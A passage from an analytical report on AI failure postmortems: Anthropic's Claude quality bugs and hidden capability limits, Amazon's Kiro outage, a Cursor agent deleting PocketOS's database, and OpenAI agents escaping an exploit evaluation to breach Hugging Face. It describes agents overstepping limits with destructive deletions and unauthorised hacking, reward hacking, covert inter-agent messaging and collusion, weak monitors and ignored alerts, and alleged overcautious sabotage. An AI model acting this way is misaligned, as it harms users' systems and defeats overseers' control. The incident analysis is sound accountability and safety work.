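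Anthropic did not explain why servers built for long texts did worse on short ones. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) guessed that the servers might compress or skip part of their input. If so, a memory-saving method lowered quality, but only for requests Anthropic never meant those servers to handle.

The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that began on the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 100 people each send 20 messages in one conversation, and 16% of requests go to the wrong server. If each message were routed separately, about 97 people would get at least one bad answer, with an average of about three each. If each conversation stayed on one server, 16 people would get only bad answers and the other 84 would get none. This helps explain why some users were furious while others thought the complainers were imagining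 things.

The second fault corrupted Claude's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. Anthropic removed the configuration on 2 September.

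The third fault was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before picking a token, Anthropic's software discards the very unlikely ones. It used a fast, approximate method to find the likely ones, and Anthropic accepted that this might miss a few improbable tokens. But the bug sometimes made the method miss the most probable token instead. If Claude were completing "The capital of France is" and gave "Paris" a probability of 97%, "Paris" could drop out, leaving Claude to choose among tokens that shared the other 3%.

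Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, which exposed the deeper bug. The bug was very hard to diagnose because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and because turning debugging tools on or off could make the bug appear or disappear. The engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

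### Were they really bugs?

These were bugs by the first two of the three questions this report asks about every case. The software departed from what its builders intended, and nobody seems to have chosen the harmful behaviour. The third question is whether anyone could have foreseen it, and the answer is less clear, because the December episode had already shown that tokens could go missing, but not why.

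Evidence beyond Anthropic's word supports this conclusion. Putting Thai characters in an English answer saves no computing power. Anthropic also published code that reproduces the compiler bug and gave it to the Google engineers responsible for the compiler, who had no obvious reason to help with a cover-up. To fix the bug, Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted what it called a "minor efficiency impact", which a company secretly cutting costs would not do.

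The routing fault barely affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, where it reached at most 0.18% and 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests, respectively. This is weaker evidence, because a company short of its own servers might also have spared those customers.

Anthropic overstated its case when it wrote that the problems users had reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", because it could hardly have known that for every complaint. The *I Like Kill Nerds* post, for example, complained about Opus 4.1. Only one of the three faults is known to have affected that model, and it ended on 28 August. Any problems with Opus 4.1 in September must have had another cause, possibly just the ordinary mistakes of a language model.

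### Tests, rollouts and privacy

The bugs were unintentional, but Anthropic had chosen how to check for them. The company said that before releasing a change, it ran standard tests, had engineers try the system by hand, and gave the change to a small "canary" group. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic admitted it had relied too much on noisy tests. It also had not been running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where they could have caught the misrouting.

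A rough calculation shows how hard the fault was to detect early on. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are normally bad, and half of the answers to misrouted requests are. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of bad answers rises only to about 5.4%. By a standard statistical formula, Anthropic would need to judge about 60,000 answers from before the fault and 60,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise. With 16% misrouted, the share rises to about 12%, and fewer than 250 answers from each period would be enough. Anthropic therefore has a good excuse for missing the fault in early August, but not for missing it on 31 August. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but the company had no ready way to match them with recent changes and did not immediately suspect the change it had made that day.

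Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricted when its engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they were trying to explain. The restrictions protected users' privacy, and few of the people complaining would have wanted the company to drop them. Anthropic kept them and promised better tools for investigating users' complaints and more sensitive tests.

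### The sequel in 2026

Similar complaints returned in spring 2026, and this time users were partly right to suspect a deliberate change. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many thought Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to save money or free computing power for its next model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the decline to three changes in the company's programming tools.

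| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default "effort" cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Worked as designed, but users found Claude less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March: old reasoning cleared once after an idle hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things | 10 April |
| 16 April: instruction to keep answers short | Less wordy answers | Claude followed it, but scored 3% lower on one coding test | 20 April |

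Only the second change contained a bug in the strict sense. The first was a design choice, made after Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company called it "the wrong tradeoff". The third was also a choice, but weeks of testing had shown no harm, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only after running a broader set of tests.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". This is true if "model" means the trained network, which had not changed. The claim is harder to accept for the product, because the company had knowingly made Claude Code think less by default. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the tool, and they could turn the effort setting back up. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that many users felt the company had not made this clear, and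 that some subscribers using other versions of Claude could not change the setting.

The motive is still in dispute. Anthropic said it wanted to cut long waits and help people stay within their usage limits, and a spokesperson denied that the company degraded models to cope with demand. Nolan pointed to recent outages and stricter limits at busy times as signs that it was short of computing power. Less thinking saves time for the user and computing power for the company, so both motives may have contributed.

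The post-mortem may not be complete either. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, found that in late February, before the first change on Anthropic's list, Claude had begun reading less code before making edits. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of Claude's reasoning without reducing it. He also said that since early February the model had been deciding for itself how much to think, which Anthropic did not count among the three causes.

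### The case for not blaming anyone

Neither post-mortem names the engineer who removed the workaround or the manager who approved the lower default. This follows a custom among software companies, the "blameless" post-mortem, in which the people involved in a failure write down what happened and what they knew at each point, on the understanding that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake will hide details that colleagues need to prevent the next one. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, helped to popularise blameless post-mortems in a 2012 essay.

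Aviation adopted the principle much earlier. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. They have sent well over a million reports, although nobody knows how many they would have sent without that protection.

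Critics object that a review that blames nobody can make a management decision look like an accident. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its tests were too noisy and did not run in enough places. It did not say whether anyone had proposed better tests and been turned down, or whether the company had put speed or cost first. Knowing why the tests were weak would be more useful than knowing which engineer removed the workaround, because it could show whether the same thing was likely to happen again.

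The aviation system suggests a partial answer, because its protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A software company could likewise protect people who make honest mistakes and still record which managers' decisions mattered, what alternatives those managers had and why they rejected them. Anthropic came closer to this in 2026 by explaining what it had weighed in lowering the default.

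Protecting an employee from an employer is also different from protecting a company from its customers. An engineer may need a promise of leniency before speaking openly, but a company that sells a product owes its customers an explanation anyway. Still, companies also respond to the threat of punishment, and the lawyers suing OpenAI have already quoted one of its post-mortems against it. That is a reason to count candour in a company's favour, but not to excuse the decisions it reveals.

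### Telling a bug from a hidden policy

Anthropic did adopt a hidden policy in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and made the model give weaker help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page technical document but, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, left it out of the launch announcement. After an outcry, it apologised and made the limits visible.

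That essay also warned that users who noticed a decline would not know whether an ordinary fault or a hidden restriction had caused it. Outsiders can narrow down the cause by sending a model the same questions every hour for several weeks. If the company were cutting quality to save computing power, the answers should get worse at busy times and improve at night. A bug is more likely to begin with a software update and continue until the next one. The testers would need many accounts, because sticky routing can hide a fault from any single user. They would also need to test the products themselves, since the changes of spring 2026 did not affect developers who connected to Claude directly.

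Detecting a restriction on one subject requires a different test, which compares pairs of equally difficult tasks on different topics. A server fault should affect both tasks in a pair, while a policy like the one in June would affect only the task on the restricted topic. Visible notices make this much easier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one set of tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Anthropic's safeguards sent to an older model. If the testers had been unable to tell the two groups apart, they would have seen only the combined figure of 22.0% and might have thought Fable 5 slightly less capable than it was.

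In November 2026 developers again accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. One built an image model with Claude's help and a better one with Google's Gemini in a sixth of the training steps, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, according to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A single comparison can't establish sabotage, because Claude may simply have done the job badly. Claude's own admissions are weak evidence too, because models nearly always apologise when accused, even if they were right, as the software entrepreneur Drew Breunig pointed out in a comment quoted by the same site.

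The best evidence would be the company's internal records of each change, showing who approved it, for what purpose, and what they did once they knew of the harm. In 2025 *I Like Kill Nerds* had asked for change logs, the share of requests sent to each kind of server, and exact release times. Anthropic's post-mortem gave figures for the misrouted requests and dates for the main changes, but not the logs. The hidden limits of June 2026 came to light because Anthropic described them in a technical document, not because users worked them out from Claude's answers.

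## Amazon's cloud outage of December 2025: "user error, not AI error"

Amazon blamed a person for an outage involving its AI coding tool, Kiro, whereas Anthropic blamed its own software for Claude's bad answers. Kiro is an agent, a program built on a language model that can run commands as well as write code. Amazon sells it to customers and uses it inside its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet.

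In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro change a live system in December 2025. Kiro set out to "delete and recreate the environment", the collection of cloud resources the system ran on, and this interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, adds that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

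Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called AI's involvement a "coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

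Neither account comes from a neutral party. Amazon has a product to protect, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous employees of a company where many engineers wanted to use rival tools. Amazon never published its internal review, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

The outage was small. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had asked about it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer went down for all of mainland China, whereas AWS said the outage affected one of two regions there. By either account, storage, databases and computing kept running. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

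### How an agent gets past a check meant for people

Access permissions and approval prompts both limit what a coding agent can do. Access permissions are rules in the cloud service that set what an account may do, such as read or delete a database. AWS groups these permissions into roles and checks every request against the role used to make it. The check is the same whether the request came from a person or a program. Approval prompts come from the agent's own software, which waits for the user's approval before running a command.

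Many companies use peer review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it reaches a live system. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. When an agent writes a change, the engineer is in effect the reviewer, but a system that works this way counts the two as one person. If the engineer's permissions allow changes without a second person's approval, the agent's plan can go live without anyone else having read it, and perhaps without the engineer having read it closely.

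Amazon's defence mixes the two controls, permissions and prompts. It blamed the permissions, but also pointed out that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. It did not say whether Kiro had asked before this deletion. If Kiro had asked and the engineer approved, that was ordinary operator error. If someone had switched the prompts off, the deletion followed from a setting chosen earlier. The senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the prompts were off, but it could also describe an engineer who approved every request.

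Kiro's documentation from 2026, which may not match the version in use that December, describes several ways to turn off the tool's permission prompts. *Managing tool permissions* explains that a user can trust a single command, a family of commands or every tool, and recommends keeping the prompts for AWS commands when working with live resources. According to *Privacy and security*, the desktop editor's default "Autopilot" mode applies file edits immediately but still asks before running commands. The editor checks only how a command begins, so a user who trusts every command starting with a harmless word also trusts whatever follows on the same line. Another page warns users not to trust all tools in production (the live system that customers use) and adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

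Even a prompt that is switched on may not be much of a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of the approved commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic cited it to justify asking less often. But after hundreds of harmless requests, a user can easily approve a destructive one out of habit.

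### Testing Amazon's argument

Amazon is right that the permission was wrong and that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* points out that a person could have made the error but didn't. However, one incident can't show how often engineers would have made the same choice.

The number of changes that engineers and agents make matters more. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but more changes at the same error rate would still produce more mistakes. Suppose 100 engineers each make 10 changes a day to live systems, and one change in 100,000 deletes something important. That produces one bad deletion every 100 days. If agents make 200 changes a day for each engineer at the same error rate, there is one every five days. A role with overly broad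 permissions that had done no harm for years could therefore become dangerous even if agents made mistakes no more often than people.

Amazon was trying hard to increase that use. A few weeks before the outage, it told its engineers that Kiro was its recommended AI development tool and that it would not support any more outside ones, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Engadget reported that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption. The goal makes "coincidence" somewhat more plausible, because if most developers use AI tools every week, many outages will involve one by chance. In this outage, though, the tool reportedly carried out the deletion itself. The goal also made it foreseeable that agents would soon be working under any existing faulty roles. Nothing suggests that Amazon told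 anyone to skip a review to meet the goal.

"User error" also leaves open who the user was. Amazon employed the engineer, controlled the system of roles, wrote Kiro's defaults and decided which changes needed a second person. The explanation therefore doesn't move responsibility outside the company, only from its product to its staff. (The unnamed engineer could be a mild case of Elish's moral crumple zone.)

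Amazon's explanation is less thorough than its own engineering advice recommends. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* recommends asking "why" about five times and, when the answer is human error, to "always ask why the human error was possible". *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* tells AWS customers that it is bad practice to identify only human errors without providing training or automation to prevent them. Cost Explorer went down because Kiro deleted its environment. Kiro could do this because it had the engineer's role. Amazon has not explained why the role was so broad or why nobody else had to approve the change.

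Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the outage. The Decoder thought this didn't fit well with the claim of simple user error. A second reviewer would catch a person's bad plan as well as an agent's, so requiring one isn't an admission that the AI was at fault. But the change suggests that Amazon's internal review went further than its public statement and found a missing check. Amazon may have left the check out earlier because reviews slow down routine work and Cost Explorer isn't critical, or because nobody had reconsidered the rules when it began using agents.

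Amazon gave a fuller explanation of a different problem in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for AI work. It said only one of the incidents involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This time it also said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than they should have. Quinn, who writes about AWS for a living, found it odd that Amazon had published two rebuttals in three weeks, because he could not recall it ever doing so over an ordinary outage. The rebuttals show how much Amazon cares about the reputation of its AI tools, but they don't show that its account was wrong.

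### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a much smaller company that makes booking software for car rental firms, and more of the people involved explained themselves in public. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a login problem. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

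This took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the data the day after that.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that had failed, and Railway for letting one request destroy a live database without confirmation. He had created the token only to manage web addresses and said he had no idea it could delete anything. He was less critical of PocketOS, which had left the token in a file and whose latest usable backup stored elsewhere was three months old. One person replying in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, blamed him, saying other customers should be fine if they didn't keep a key "in a random file like this guy did".

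In a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with an all-powerful token. He also acknowledged that it had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by his colleague Abdelwahab, describes the design more frankly. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted it at once. Automated scripts had long relied on immediate deletion. So Railway, like Amazon, had a safeguard for people that an agent could miss by taking another route.

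Abdelwahab also wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made it obvious which one to choose. The tokens he described restrict a program to one project or environment, which only partly answers Crane, who wanted tokens limited to particular operations. A token for managing a live site's web addresses would presumably still need access to the live environment, and might still have been able to delete its data.

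Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but quoted neither. In *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, a forum thread about another deletion, someone apparently on Cursor's staff made much the same defence as Amazon, telling the user that the agent runs commands on request or under rules "that the user configures".

Many headlines blamed the agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* is typical. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly named Anthropic as Cursor's operator and described the agent as apologising. The apology came from a text the agent produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. Like Grok's, this text is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but it quotes a rule that can be compared with the event: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless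 the user asks. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent had sent a command to a cloud provider, so it violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. The deletion was still a fault in the agent, since nobody had wanted it, whereas Railway's system did what Railway had designed it to do.

### Which repair follows from which explanation

| Explanation | Repair it suggests | Weakness |
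|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role was too broad (Amazon) | Correct the role | Other faulty roles remain until someone finds them |
| The agent went rogue (Cooper, headlines) | A better model or stricter instructions | PocketOS already had a leading model and written rules |
| The user set up the tool badly (the Cursor forum reply) | More prompts and lists of forbidden commands | Users approve out of habit and can't list every danger |
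| The customer left a token lying around (a Railway user) | Keep tokens where agents can't find them | Any token that someone misplaces is just as powerful |
| The provider allowed instant, total deletion (Crane) | Narrower tokens, separate backups and confirmation that an agent can't give | Scripts that run unattended can't wait for a person |

Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. This was milder than the confirmation Crane had demanded, and it lets scripts run unattended. It also helps whichever explanation is right, because a customer can undo a deletion by a faulty agent, a tired engineer or a thief with a stolen token. The drawback is that data a customer does want deleted remains for two more days. The delay can't help with actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email or making a payment, so a company still has to decide in advance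 which of those an agent may take alone.

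## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this. Headline writers used the word "rogue", as Railway's chief executive had in April when blaming an agent for deleting PocketOS's data. OpenAI first described the break-in as a security incident and, five weeks later, as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Some critics said the new label hid decisions by OpenAI's managers. Others thought the company still didn't understand what its models had learned to do.

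### From "security incident" to "misalignment"

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and said they had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". It mainly concluded that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. It mentioned alignment only in the last item on a list of planned improvements.

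Some early coverage described the software as the main actor. ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the attack to the AI system's "malfunction". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also noted that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because a hacking offence requires someone to have hacked knowingly. An account in which the agents acted alone may therefore help OpenAI's legal defence as well as its reputation.

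OpenAI's language changed over the summer. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July a spokesperson was calling the incident "an important moment for AI safety". In August Sam Altman, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, said that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the incident as a "warning shot".

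The change may reflect new evidence rather than spin. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and much of its evidence for misalignment came from a later review of the models' training. "Misalignment" is also a less comfortable term than "security incident" for a company that sells AI models, since any company can have a security incident.

### What the models had learned

In August OpenAI said four patterns had contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traced much of this to reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that had taught ChatGPT to flatter its users.

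Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the trainers didn't intend. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one training run. That run contributed to the main model involved in the intrusion, a research model OpenAI never planned to release.

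OpenAI's clearest figures are on persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and it let some reason for far longer than its customers can. OpenAI identified the unsolved tasks from its own records of earlier attempts, so it could presumably have counted them before the test.

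Outside investigators found a similar link. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed the automatic grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

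Training can produce this kind of persistence. Suppose, for example, that a finished task earns 1 point and giving up earns nothing. On an impossible task, honest work always scores zero, while a trick with a 2% chance of fooling the grader scores 0.02 points on average. Training will favour the trick unless something penalises it. If an agent instead earned 0.2 points for reporting that it couldn't do the task, cheating would score higher on average only if it worked more than 20% of the time.

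The drawback is that an agent with a 10% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better by quitting. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This avoids some of the problem only if the grader can tell a broken task from a hard one.

The other two patterns concern how agents treated one another. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to tasks it wanted them to do alone. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. During the incident, one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", while some others refused to take part.

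In its technical report, published the same day as the blog post, OpenAI played down how far these lessons extend by attributing the break-in to an "outlier scenario" and a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Similar behaviour was not rare, though this exact combination of events may have been. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the nonprofit evaluator METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

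### The safeguards OpenAI left off

When OpenAI sells access to its models, it adds protective instructions, filters and a second model that can review risky actions. The company explained in July that it had "intentionally not enabled" these safeguards during ExploitGym because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

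Testers have good reason to turn off a filter that blocks hacking when they want to measure a model's full ability. They have less reason to leave the test unmonitored, because software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at finding flaws. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Its only explanation has been that its monitoring had historically focused on coding. Cost may have played a part, since monitoring takes computing power. As with Uber's test car, an experimental version of the system ran with fewer protections than the version customers could buy.

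OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the result is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have detected in July.

An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI's staff had already let several warnings pass. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They fixed the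 flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI said the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

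In an August blog post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that month it wrote "could have". Only the first wording is an admission of a mistake. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI has not explained why the team in May didn't raise the alarm.

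### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the words "misaligned" and "rogue" wrongly direct investigators to the model. They write that a model has no independent intent and that its outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". They warn that an inquiry that begins by asking why the model misbehaved may build the company's defence, because it treats the event as new and mysterious.

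They prefer the term "AI model hazards", developed in their report published by Princeton University, for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards that a company can be held accountable for. They set out a 64-day timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures, to show that the Hugging Face break-in was such a failure.

| Date (2026) | Nguyen and colleagues' account | What the original reports add or correct |
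|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access but shut nothing down | OpenAI dates the observation only to "around the same time" |
| 27 June | Staff overrode an alert; about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages | OpenAI confirms the alert and the advice to continue, but the message figures are for 8 to 13 July |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise, made partial fixes and resumed the tests | The dates match; OpenAI adds that the leaders didn't know about the message board |
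| 10–13 July | 700 agents took part in the breach | Wijk and colleagues give the same figure; the compromise itself began on 11 July |
| 19–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found one more still running on 29 July | The dates match, but OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on 19 July |

Most of the sequence is accurate, but the misplaced figures give the false impression that staff in June dismissed an alert about more than a thousand agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages. Those messages came from a later board, which agents set up after OpenAI had rebuilt the system. The size of the June board is unclear. The 64 days also include the time until the last stray copy of the model was discovered. OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after 26 May, which is still a long time.

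Nguyen and colleagues also claim that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI's experiments with its customer safeguards support this claim, since ordinary instructions and software greatly reduced the behaviour. But the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, one day after OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests. This suggests controlling them would have taken more than competent repairs.

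"Rogue" is the less accurate of the two labels they criticise, because the agents hadn't abandoned their job for purposes of their own. They were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, using habits that its training had rewarded. "Misaligned" is more accurate. It describes a gap between what the company wanted and what the model did, but doesn't explain how the gap arose. OpenAI's statement that "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions is also accurate but incomplete, because people at the company had seen some of the earlier behaviour and let the tests continue.

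### The opposite complaint

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made the incident sound too ordinary. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, written soon after the August reports, he complained that the company considered the problem "mostly prosaic", meaning fixable faults in tests, security and training tasks. He welcomed most of OpenAI's planned repairs but doubted they would be enough.

He mainly criticized the "outlier scenario". He argued that large sets of tasks will always contain some impossible ones, because tasks break and people make mistakes. Companies also deliberately make their models persistent because persistence is useful. Two of the three ingredients in OpenAI's rare combination are therefore normal, and the third, messages between agents, followed partly from the first two. He wrote that an alignment plan must survive "continuous prosaic errors" to count as a plan at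 all.

Mowshowitz also distinguished stopping bad behaviour from removing the tendency behind it. OpenAI described its customer safeguards as ways to "reduce misalignment", but a model that would attack other systems without those safeguards may still have the tendency when they are on. Similarly, fixing each loophole that agents find in training doesn't stop them from looking for loopholes. He had made the point in July in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, where he concluded that OpenAI had to fix its training and added, "We do not know how to do that."

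Others reached similar conclusions. Scott Alexander, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, called the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares deployment safeguards to police and prisons, which deal with people whose upbringing has failed to make them behave. The essay argues that turning off the safeguards could be reasonable, because it shows what a model is like without them, but that this doesn't explain why the model's "upbringing" had failed so badly that more than half of about 1,000 agents joined the attack and none told a human.

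Mowshowitz considered OpenAI staff's failure to pass on warnings "by far the biggest and most alarming" of all, though this criticism doesn't excuse the company's managers. He could understand most of the other failures, but not how people could see agents messaging each other during training and carry on.

### Do the explanations conflict?

The two explanations conflict less than their wording suggests, because OpenAI's staff chose how to train its models, including which tasks to use, what to reward, how long to let agents keep trying and how closely to check how they earned high scores. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* combines them, tracing both GPT-4o's flattery and the Hugging Face break-in to a habit of rewarding results without enough regard for what else the model was learning. The experts who spoke to Booth (2026) for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*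 likewise found a combination of gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment.

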